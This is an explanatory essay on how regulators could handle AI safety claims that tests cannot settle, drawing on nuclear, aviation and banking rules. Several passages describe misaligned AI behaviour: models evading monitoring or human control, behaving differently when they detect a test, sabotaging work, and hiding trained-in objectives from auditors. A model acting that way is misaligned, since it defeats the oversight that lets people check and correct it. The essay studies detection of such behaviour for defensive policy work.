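OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has something similar in its tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection "across a variety of evaluation methods". In the third tier, monitoring the model and its written reasoning cannot reliably "detect or rule out" that it is evading human control, so the tier describes a failure of monitoring as well as an ability of the model. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so the third isn't yet a firm threshold. It also requires the model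 to surpass the most expert humans in most complex projects, so a weaker model that nobody could monitor wouldn't clearly fit.

OpenAI has since suggested that developers agree on common limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December, reports that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open the exact limit and how a developer would pass the check.

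### Safety cases

If tests can't rule a danger out, the developer needs another reason to believe its model is safe. A safety case sets out that reason in full. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that each case applies to a given context of use and that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

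For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues list three types of argument that a safety case can use:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions.

An inconclusive capability test undermines the inability argument, so the developer must rely more on the other arguments. The ministry's supplier might argue that filters stop nerve-agent questions and that staff review suspicious accounts. That is a control argument, which needs different evidence from the original claim that the model didn't know the chemistry.

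On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The requirement would apply much earlier than a release decision, which matters because a model can attack other systems during training. OpenAI wants the documents to become full safety cases eventually, but calls this an aspiration. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

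Under the principles described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

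The veto lets a single unconvinced reviewer stop a run. However, the reviewers that IT之家 names, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the developer and may share its interest in continuing. The blogger thezvi is unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it is now.

### Weak tests can still avoid the rule

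A "cannot rule out" rule penalizes weak testing only if weak tests count as inconclusive. Otherwise, a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can run a weak test for nerve-agent knowledge, get a low score and claim to have ruled the danger out. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that current evaluations were extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to bring out what models could do. If so, many honest developers would also have ruled out dangers on the basis of weak tests.

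Weak testing can also trigger the rule unnecessarily. A small company that can't afford expert chemists may be unable to rule out a danger that a richer competitor could rule out for an identical model. The small company would then have to pay for safeguards that its competitor would not.

The regulator can partly solve both problems by deciding in advance what evidence rules a danger out, including how much elicitation effort is required and how often the testers must find the danger in a model known to have it. The EU Code partly does this by setting standards for tests and outside evaluators, but it doesn't set a pass mark for either, so two signatories could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. A public testing body could run the expensive tests for small companies. The Code already lets these companies ask the AI Office for support or resources when they arrange outside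 evaluations.

### How much doubt is too much

No test can remove all doubt. A rule that applies whenever a danger "cannot be ruled out" would, if read literally, cover every model that can answer a chemistry question. Testers could also always ask for another month of testing.

The regulator therefore has to choose how much doubt it will accept. One way is to use Kaur's formula for the evidence required, which implies that testing can stop when the odds that a model is dangerous fall to 1/*L*, where *L* is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If release is 100 times worse, the odds must fall to 1 to 100. Suppose the ministry starts with even odds on the nerve-agent question, and each failed campaign by expert chemists divides the odds by nine. The odds are 1 to 81 after two independent campaigns and 1 to 729 after three, so the ministry needs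 three.

People will disagree about *L* and about how much a failed campaign should change the odds. They can at least argue about both numbers before testing begins, when nobody knows which answer would favour the supplier.

A rule can also set a deadline for ruling out a danger and require precautions if the deadline passes. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A regulator could similarly give a supplier three months to support its claim that a system is safe, and require safeguards if the supplier failed to do so.

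For some dangers, no amount of spending on tests will remove the doubt, and models will stay under the rule indefinitely. That is tolerable if the rule only requires something modest, such as extra monitoring, but much less so if it bans the model. Another problem is that if companies treat every new model as High, the ministry can't use the label to tell models with a demonstrated dangerous capability from those whose tests were inconclusive. Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to report which reason applied.

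### Safeguards need tests too

Once a developer relies on safeguards, someone has to show that they work. Claiming that no attacker can get past the supplier's filter is also a rule-out claim, so it has the same limits as the others. If 520 independent attacks all fail, up to 0.57% of similar attacks could still succeed, and a new kind of attack might succeed far more often. The EU Code requires companies to test their safeguards by attacking them, and to test more thoroughly the more they rely on them. It also calls for estimates of how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

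The problem is often easier to manage for safeguards than for capabilities. Testers know what a filter should block, and can check whether it does by sending it dangerous answers from an unprotected version of the model. They can repeat the check after release and fix any failures they find. One safeguard can also catch what another misses. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and account monitoring independently misses 5% of those, only 0.25% get past both. The figure would be higher if requests that got past one safeguard were more likely to get past the other.

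This reply works best when the threat is a person misusing the model through a service the developer controls. It is weaker when the model itself might work against the safeguards. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Showing that a safeguard works would then depend partly on evidence about the model that operates it, and that model could be just as hard to evaluate.

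Filters and account checks can't make up for inconclusive tests if anyone can download the model, because users can remove its safeguards and the supplier can't monitor what they do. If the supplier can't rule out that such a model would help someone make a nerve agent, it would have to keep the weights private until it had better evidence, because it can't recall copies once people have them.

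## How nuclear, aviation and banking regulators limit what testing may claim

By the early 1990s, airliners relied on computers for flight control, and engineers were designing computerized shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. Regulators had to decide how reliable they could consider software that had never failed in a test. Britain's nuclear regulator caps the reliability that an operator may claim for such software, while aviation authorities assign it no failure probability. Banking rules impose higher costs on a bank when its model is based on too little data.

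### A failure rate too low to test

The best-known reliability requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, any of which could bring it down if it failed.

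Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours by testing. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to prompts, so a 95% upper bound at that rate requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked with a stricter version of the requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. They calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure if they ran several copies at once:

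| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. A test that stops at the first failure also gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so getting a good estimate would take even longer.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and assumed that the software would keep improving at the same pace. One program would have needed 23 fixes to meet the standard, and the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold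 while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

The one exception is a system whose use can be simulated much faster than it happens. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a year of testing at normal speed covers only a year of flight. If a system acted once a day and testers could simulate each action in a tenth of a second, testing it to Butler and Finelli's standard would take about 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems were like this, but a language model that answers questions comes closer. The health ministry's supplier could run a year's worth of questions in parallel in far less than a year. It would still have to judge whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than running the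 test.

### What a long clean run is worth

Suppose software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who started with no view about its reliability should put the chance of another *t* hours without a failure at

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours without a failure, a 91% chance of getting through the next 100, a 50% chance for the next 1,000, and a 9% chance for the next 10,000. A failure-free run therefore gives even odds of another run of the same length. For even odds of lasting a billion hours, the software must first run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

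An expert rarely starts with no view. In the general version of the formula, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe what the expert believed before the test, and the chance becomes

[(*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub>) / (*b* + *t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)]<sup>*a*</sup>.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000,000, the expert believes before testing that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. A 1,000-hour test without a failure raises *b* only to 1,001,000. The expert had almost all of the final confidence before the test began, so a regulator should ask where that confidence came from.

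It might come from the development method. If a method has produced a good enough product every time in *n* projects, and the observer again started with no view, the chance that the next product will be good enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. That is far below the near-certainty that a flight-control system needs, and it assumes that the next project resembles the last ten. An AI developer that appeals to its experience with earlier models is also limited by how few there have been. Twelve trouble-free models would give 93% for the thirteenth, if it resembled the first twelve.

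Mathematical proof helps with some software, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description is wrong, the aircraft may be unsafe even if the proof is valid.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a team could build software that meets the one-in-a-billion standard but have no way of knowing this until it had been in use for a very long time.

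### Backups that fail together

An engineer who can't make one program reliable enough might have three teams each write a version and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. The engineer could then test each version's failure rate and calculate the system's rate from the results.

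Separately written versions of a program do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong.

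Testing can't easily reveal whether versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Someone who took that as evidence of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

### The British nuclear cap

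A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so its reliability is measured by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), sets one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system.

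That is the ceiling after a great deal of work. The default is far lower. Unless the operator can justify something better, the claim should be limited to about three failures in ten. To improve on the default, the operator has to show that it produced the software to a high standard, and that a separate team examined the finished product and found no significant faults. The permitted claim then depends on the safety class, which reflects how much the plant relies on the system:

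| Safety class | Usual initial claim | Best claim if the case is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Operators can support these claims with statistical testing, which ONR highly recommends. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For the "best estimate" analysts use to model the risk of the whole plant, 50% confidence and about 7,000 tests may be enough.

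The tests count only if testers draw them at random from the situations the system will face, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every test must start with the system in an identical state, and the tested system must have the same configuration as the one in the plant. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each result is correct, which ONR admits can be a challenge. The method works only for systems that respond to demands, not for those that run continuously.

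By the same arithmetic, about 460,000 failure-free tests would support a claim of one in 100,000, but ONR would still accept no claim better than one in 10,000. It bases this limit on current techniques and on factors such as the software's complexity, and would consider a better figure only if software engineering advanced enough to support one.

Littlewood and Strigini's paper helps to explain why, past some point, more tests don't support a stronger claim. Every test result depends on assumptions, for example that the test situations resemble the real ones. A cautious analyst treats the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the assumption is false, the analyst can't claim a failure rate much below one in 1,000, even after 460,000 tests without a failure.

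Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft of the British guidance that already had a limit of one in 10,000, and the 2023 guide, due for review in December 2026, has the same limit. Despite three decades of progress in software, the regulator is evidently still not persuaded that anyone can justify a stronger claim.

### Protection beyond the cap

Some reactors need more reliability than the cap allows. At Sizewell B in England, the protection system as a whole had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The designers typically credited the main system with one failure in 1,000 demands and the secondary system with one in 10,000, and multiplied the two. This relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware, with little in common with the computers it backed up.

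ONR still expects a simple hardware backup when a plant needs a chance of failure below one in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, but it considers that significant research has not yet settled how to show that two complex computer systems fail independently.

Operators might try to get around the cap by combining small claims for many weak systems. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of this, and to accept a combined claim of no better than about one failure in ten for several low-integrity systems in the same chain of events. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) adds that if the fault that starts an accident could also disable a safety system, the operator should get no credit for that system unless the operator can show that this dependence does no harm.

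If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine how it produced the software to see whether similar faults remain, and then repeat a sufficient part of the independent checks. An AI developer has completed only the first of these steps if it trains a model to refuse the particular prompts that testers used to break it and then reports that those prompts no longer work.

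### What the nuclear regulator has said about AI

ONR has started to consider AI but has not taken a formal position. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI. Both would use supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, to interpret images. The project found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation.

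According to the report, nuclear sites have put few AI systems into operation, particularly for safety-related functions, and experts may not agree on how to show that such systems are dependable. ONR suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. This is like requiring a hardware backup, except that the operator might later remove the extra protection. A route map prepared for ONR (2026) relates the risk of deploying an AI system to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

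An earlier trial of the same process led to a stricter recommendation about data. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, operators should assume that existing training data is no longer adequate when they move an AI system to a new operation or phase. Operators would then have to show that the old evidence still applies.

No separate numerical cap for AI is known. The default claim of three failures in ten covers safety systems that incorporate complex technology, which presumably include neural networks. Justifying a lower failure rate could be hard. For the most important systems, ONR expects a separate team to analyse the source code, and someone to translate the machine code back into a form that can be compared with the specification. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its trained weights, so its source code reveals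 little about what it will do, and a model trained on examples may have no complete specification to compare it with.

### Aviation gives software no number

In aviation, by contrast, the American one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note. The drafters of the main standard for airborne software considered setting limits on the probability of software errors but decided against it, because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* records that a later edition of the standard takes much the same view of methods that predict reliability from measurements made during development.

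The standard instead gives each piece of software an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much the developer has to do. At level A, for example, tests must show that every condition in every decision can by itself change that decision's outcome. An inspector can check whether the developer did this, but the result doesn't translate into a failure rate.

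Littlewood and Strigini think that if the safety of an aircraft depends on a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and nobody can show that the software achieves it, good practice and thorough documentation don't supply the missing evidence. They also report the opposing argument that a number no one can verify is useless for deciding whether to approve an aircraft, and may mainly help lawyers after a crash. Regulators had long approved hardware without estimating the probability of design faults, which was often reasonable because the designs were simple and changed little from one generation to the next.

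The defence is weaker for software, and weaker again for AI models, which are complex and change a lot between generations. Process rules also work best when engineers design a system to be checked. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, but developers design general-purpose models mainly to perform well. Required steps could still make developers more careful, but the health ministry would learn from an AI "level A" only how hard its supplier had worked, not how often the model would give dangerous advice about doses.

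### Banking counts the data

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, has a rule that comes closer to a threshold on evaluability. Banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Such a model contains many risk factors, which are prices and rates that affect the value of what the bank holds. Under the Committee's 2019 standard, a factor qualifies for the model only if there are enough real prices for it, from actual trades or firm quotes. The bank can pass the test in either of two ways:

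- at least 24 real price observations in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four
- at least 100 real price observations in the previous 12 months

These counts are unverified against the standard's current text, and national rules may differ.

A factor that fails is "non-modellable". The bank may keep the investment, but it has to calculate the capital for that factor separately, using a stress scenario at least as cautious as the treatment of the factors that passed. This usually requires more capital. A bond that traded once a month would fail because it has only 12 observations a year, even if the bank's model had priced it accurately so far.

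The test has an obvious weakness. It treats 24 prices from a calm year the same as 24 from a turbulent one, so the count doesn't show whether the prices will be any guide in a crisis. But supervisors can apply the rule without first deciding whether the bank's model is good or proving that the investment is dangerous before they ask for more capital.

### What happens when a system crosses the line

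All of these rules accept that test results can run out. They differ in what they measure and in what they make the regulated company do:

| Rule | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear cap | The best claim that current techniques can support for software of this kind | The operator gets no credit beyond the cap and must add different protection |
| Aviation assurance level | How bad a failure would be | The developer must do more during design and testing; nobody assigns a failure rate |
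| Basel data test | How many real prices exist for a risk factor | The bank loses the use of its model for that factor and holds more capital |

None of these limits is a ban. A reactor can run software even if nobody can show that its failure probability is below one in 10,000, provided something else would also stop an accident. This approach is less strict than Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development when a developer can't defend its tests. It is also easier to apply consistently, because the regulator chose the number before it saw the product.

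The health ministry could copy the nuclear approach for dangerous advice about doses. At a million questions a month, with claims capped at one failure in 10,000, it would have to assume up to 1,200 dangerous answers a year, whatever the supplier's tests had found. The ministry tolerates one a year, so it would need a backup that caught all but one in 1,200, such as a fixed table of maximum doses that blocks any answer exceeding them. Under the nuclear default of three failures in ten, it would have to assume 3.6 million dangerous answers a year, and the table would provide nearly all the protection. These failure rates come from reactors and have no special authority for language models, but the calculation shows that a cap requires the ministry to prove safety mainly through the backup rather than the model.

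### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The example works because a dose is a number that a simple program can check. The ministry could similarly protect patients' files with ordinary access controls that block the model from any file it doesn't need. No such table exists for requests for help with a nerve agent. The filters that block dangerous chemistry are usually AI models themselves, trained on similar material, and they may miss the same cleverly worded requests that get past the main model. Knight and Leveson's programmers made matching mistakes although they shared only the problem. The nuclear rule about dependent safety systems suggests giving little or no credit to a copy of a model that a developer uses to watch another copy.

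General-purpose models also lack a defined demand. A reactor protection system has a short list of jobs, and engineers can estimate how often each will arise. That estimate lets 46,000 tests support a claim about the plant. Nobody can write such a list for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that no one knew how to predict its reliability in a new setting from tests in an old one. A regulator can avoid this problem by capping claims about one use at a time. This works for the ministry's medicine questions, which are a fairly well-defined demand, but not for a claim of "no catastrophic misuse by anyone".

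The tested system also has to stay the same. ONR requires tests on the configuration that will operate in the plant, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a single bad fix can make software. Yet World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators mention continual retraining as a possible advantage of AI. Under ONR's rules for statistical testing, each retrained version would presumably need another 46,000 failure-free results.

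A more basic difference is that reactor software can't detect when engineers are testing it. Every test must start from an identical state so that one result doesn't affect the next, and engineers can ensure this by resetting the machine. They can reset a language model too, but if it detects the test from its contents and behaves differently as a result, the formula for clean runs predicts only how it will do on more tests. A million clean tests would give even odds of passing another million, but they wouldn't predict how the model behaves with patients.

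Records of real use avoid that problem, because the next million questions from the public should resemble the last million. If the ministry's model went a month without a dangerous answer, then by the formula, the chance of another month without one would be 50%. The record is useful only if the ministry notices every dangerous answer.

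## Setting a threshold on evaluability itself

The rules for reactors and banks limit what a company may claim when its tests or data are inadequate. An AI regulator could do the same by refusing any safety claim that the available tests can't support. No AI law in force appears to do this outright, so anyone drafting such a threshold has to assemble it from research proposals and parts of existing rules.

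### Starting from the claim

The same model can be easy to test for one purpose and almost impossible to test for another, so the threshold has to apply to a specific claim about the model. A usable claim has to specify the system, its use, the harm and the highest rate of harm the regulator will tolerate. An example is the claim that the model in the ministry's medicine service replies offensively to at most one question in 100. Simply claiming that the model is safe would leave out most of these details.

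*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, counts the prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards as part of the system, along with the model. A model that scores well on a benchmark may still have access to a tool that moves money.

The use matters because the public may not get the same results from a model as testers do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people worked on medical scenarios. Those using a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. The health ministry would not have discovered this by marking the model's answers.

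A rate also needs a denominator, so the rule must define what counts as a case. Suppose the ministry will tolerate catastrophic assistance, such as usable help with a nerve agent, in at most one case in a million. If every question counts, a service that answers a million questions a month could give such help once a month. If only requests for such help count, and the ministry receives 100 of them a month (an invented figure), the same rate allows it about once every 833 years.

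### Five criteria for the evidence

A regulator could accept test results in support of a claim only if they met these criteria:

| Criterion | What to measure | Who measures it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough trials | Harmful results in independent trials that resemble real use | The testers, after the regulator has set the tolerable rate | The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is no higher than the tolerable rate |
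| Headroom | The gap between the best models' scores and the highest score a model can legitimately reach | The body that maintains the test | Stronger models still score clearly higher |
| Detection rate | How many planted faults the testers find, and how many sound systems they wrongly flag | An outside body that plants the faults and keeps the answers | Both rates meet levels fixed beforehand |
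| Access | What the testers could inspect and change | The regulator | At least as much access as the testers had when they achieved their detection rate |
| Replication | Whether a second team, starting afresh, reaches the same conclusion | A team with no stake in the result | Both teams give the same verdict on the claim |

Headroom matters only when a developer relies on a low score to argue that its model lacks an ability. The other criteria apply more widely.

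The calculation used for clean trials can also set a target for tests with planted faults. If testers catch all 29 planted faults, they have shown with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of such faults. If they also raise no false alarms on 29 sound systems, they have shown with the same confidence that their false-alarm rate is at most 10%. At those rates, a clean result from them would cut the odds of a fault at least ninefold.

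Published experiments are much smaller or much less successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign versions, and a human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. But an auditor who detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. Working alone, the agent found only one saboteur, because its summaries lost the evidence among some 2,100 transcripts.

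*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to confess it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, the experiment couldn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

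*AuditBench* also complicates the access criterion. The best tool sent the models raw text without the usual chat format, which requires more access than a customer has but doesn't require the models' internals. Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse overall. This suggests that regulators should ask for the access a proven method needs rather than assume that more access means better detection. It doesn't refute Seth and Sankarapu's case for internal evidence, because *AuditBench* didn't test the combination of methods they propose, and its investigator sometimes used good tools badly.

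R-BED distinguishes four degrees of independence for replication: the team that built or runs the system, a separate team under the same management, an independent function within the organisation, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome. It doesn't accept self-assessment alone where severe or irreversible harm is possible. Caban would also require testers to report how far their raters agree, because a result is incomplete without it.

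A system should have to meet every criterion that applies to the claim. If the criteria were averaged, a million clean trials could compensate for the testers' inability to detect the fault.

### One model and three claims

Suppose the ministry's supplier makes three claims about its model. Every test result in this example is invented.

**The claim is that the system gives offensive replies to at most one question in 100.** Testers draw 1,000 questions at random from the public's past enquiries, and raters mark four of the replies as offensive, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.91%. The raters also catch all 59 offensive replies that an outside body planted among the replies, so they catch at least 95% of such replies. Allowing for any they may have missed raises the bound to 0.96%, still below 1%. A second team gets a similar result, and the claim passes.

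It passes narrowly, since a fifth offensive reply would have put the bound at 1.05% before any correction. A model with a true rate of only 0.5% would pass a test of this size about 44% of the time. It would nearly always pass a test with 5,000 questions, so a supplier with a good model has reason to pay for a larger test.

A supplier claims that its model gives catastrophic assistance in at most one request in a million. Testers send 10,000 requests for help with a nerve agent and get no usable answer. At 95% confidence, that result puts the upper bound on the rate at about one in 3,300. Supporting the claim would take roughly three million requests with no usable answer. The supplier also can't argue that the model is too weak to help, because it scores 96% on the chemistry test and the best models score 97%.

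The supplier also hires expert chemists. In earlier tests, they extracted a recipe in all 29 campaigns against models that had the knowledge and raised no false alarms in 29 campaigns against models that lacked it. They fail to extract one from the ministry's model in three independent campaigns. This is strong evidence that chemists of this skill can't get a recipe out of the model in the time allowed. The ministry may find that more useful than the original claim, but it isn't evidence about a rate of one in a million.

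The claim that the system has **no hidden objectives** has no tolerable rate from which to calculate a number of trials. The auditors have found 17 of 29 planted objectives (59%), which is about the best rate in *AuditBench*, but the ministry requires 90%. Even with no false alarms, a clean audit would lower a 10% probability of a hidden objective only to 4.4%. The supplier has also given the auditors only ordinary chat access, although they needed raw text access to find the 17.

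| Criterion | Offensive replies | Catastrophic assistance | No hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough trials | Pass: 4 in 1,000 | Fail: 0 in 10,000, with about 3 million needed | No number can be calculated |
| Headroom | Not needed | Fail: 96% against a best score of 97% | Not needed |
| Detection rate | Pass: 59 of 59 | Pass for expert campaigns: 29 of 29 | Fail: 17 of 29 |
| Access | Pass: outputs are enough | Pass: a version without safeguards | Fail: chat only |
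| Replication | Pass | Pass: the second team also got 0 in 10,000 | Fail: the second team couldn't decide |
| Result | Supported | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The ministry knows which claims it may rely on and what evidence is missing for the others, although it still doesn't know whether the model would help a poisoner or has aims of its own.

### The evaluability gap and related proposals

In their June 2026 paper, Srivastava and Sah apply the evaluability gap, a shortage of evidence for a decision, to whether a system is worth its cost as well as whether it is safe to run. They want the evidence to have six properties:

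- **observability:** someone can see the outcomes that matter
- **attributability:** someone can separate the system's effects from other causes
- **intervenability:** the organisation can change the system or switch it off, both to test it and to respond to failures
- **verifiability:** an independent party can audit the evidence and repeat the analysis
- **calibration:** conclusions stated with 90% confidence turn out to be right about 90% of the time
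- **temporal validity:** the evidence still applies to the current system and conditions

Srivastava and Sah consider calibration and temporal validity the most neglected. In their example, two organisations each report 95% confidence that a system is operating safely. Such statements are right 95% of the time for one organisation and 65% for the other, so the same number means different things. A regulator could use planted faults to find out which kind of organisation it is dealing with.

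Evidence also ages. As an illustration, the paper lets confidence fall exponentially from its starting value, Conf<sub>0</sub>:

Conf ≈ Conf<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>−λ(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>,

where λ is the rate of decay and *t* − *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time since the evidence was collected. If confidence starts at 0.95 and λ is 0.01 a week (an invented rate), it drops below a required 0.90 after a little over five weeks. Srivastava and Sah warn that real decay is often abrupt, for example when a developer retrains the model. A regulator would do better to tie retesting to such events than to this curve.

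In the framework, producers collect the evidence, verifiers check it, and adjudicators set the required confidence and decide. When the evidence falls short, the organisation can gather more, postpone the decision or add other controls. But the framework gives no formula for combining the six properties, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. It also doesn't deal with organisations that manipulate their own evidence, which Srivastava and Sah call a serious gap. The gap would matter more in law, where a company's permission to sell could depend on the result.

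Srivastava's R-BED, a preprint from November 2026, comes closer to a usable rule. It gives each claim one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate is supported only if the upper bound on the rate is no higher than a limit fixed before the test. A system may not go into full use while a claim connected with a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. This rule is in effect an evaluability threshold, although it binds only organisations that choose to adopt it. Srivastava reports no empirical validation, and acknowledges that a record could satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

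Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" for systems that make claims about people. Suppose an employer's model accurately predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and the employer treats a low prediction as a sign of laziness. The evidence supports the prediction but not the judgement of character. The employer would have to narrow the claim, find more evidence or withdraw it, and might have to reconsider the applicants it had rejected. This approach also suits safety claims, because it penalises a company for claiming more than its evidence supports.

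Seth and Sankarapu would write part of the distinction into law, with one standard of proof for bounded claims, such as a limit on bias in a specified test, and another for claims that a model lacks some hidden property.

### Difficulties and replies

The detection-rate criterion uses one test to certify another, but the certifying test might need certifying too, and so on without end. Planting faults, as Anthropic did in the hidden-objective study, stops this regress because whoever plants a fault knows what the test should find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that outside parties can also build models with planted faults to check the methods companies use internally.

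The weakness is that the detection rate depends on how the fault was planted. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared when they had learned it from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess. Results also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also received summaries from another auditing tool, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A regulator should therefore require several planting methods and kinds of fault, and judge testers by their worst result.

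The tolerable rate is often unknown or disputed. When evidence leaves a range of possibilities, Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether the same action would be justified throughout the range. The ministry could apply this to its own disagreement, which matters only when the evidence meets the looser limit but not the stricter one. If some officials would accept one offensive reply in 100 and others only one in 500, about 1,500 clean trials would satisfy both groups. If they disagree over whether catastrophic assistance should occur in at most one request in 100,000 or one in ten million, the 10,000 trials are too few either way.

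Better tests will also change which safety claims developers can support. A claim that nobody can support in 2027 may be easy to support in 2028, and a new method of attack may undermine one that a regulator has already accepted. Developers can reasonably ask for notice of these changes. The law could fix the standard of proof, list the approved methods in a separate dated document, and give developers time to retest whenever the list changes.

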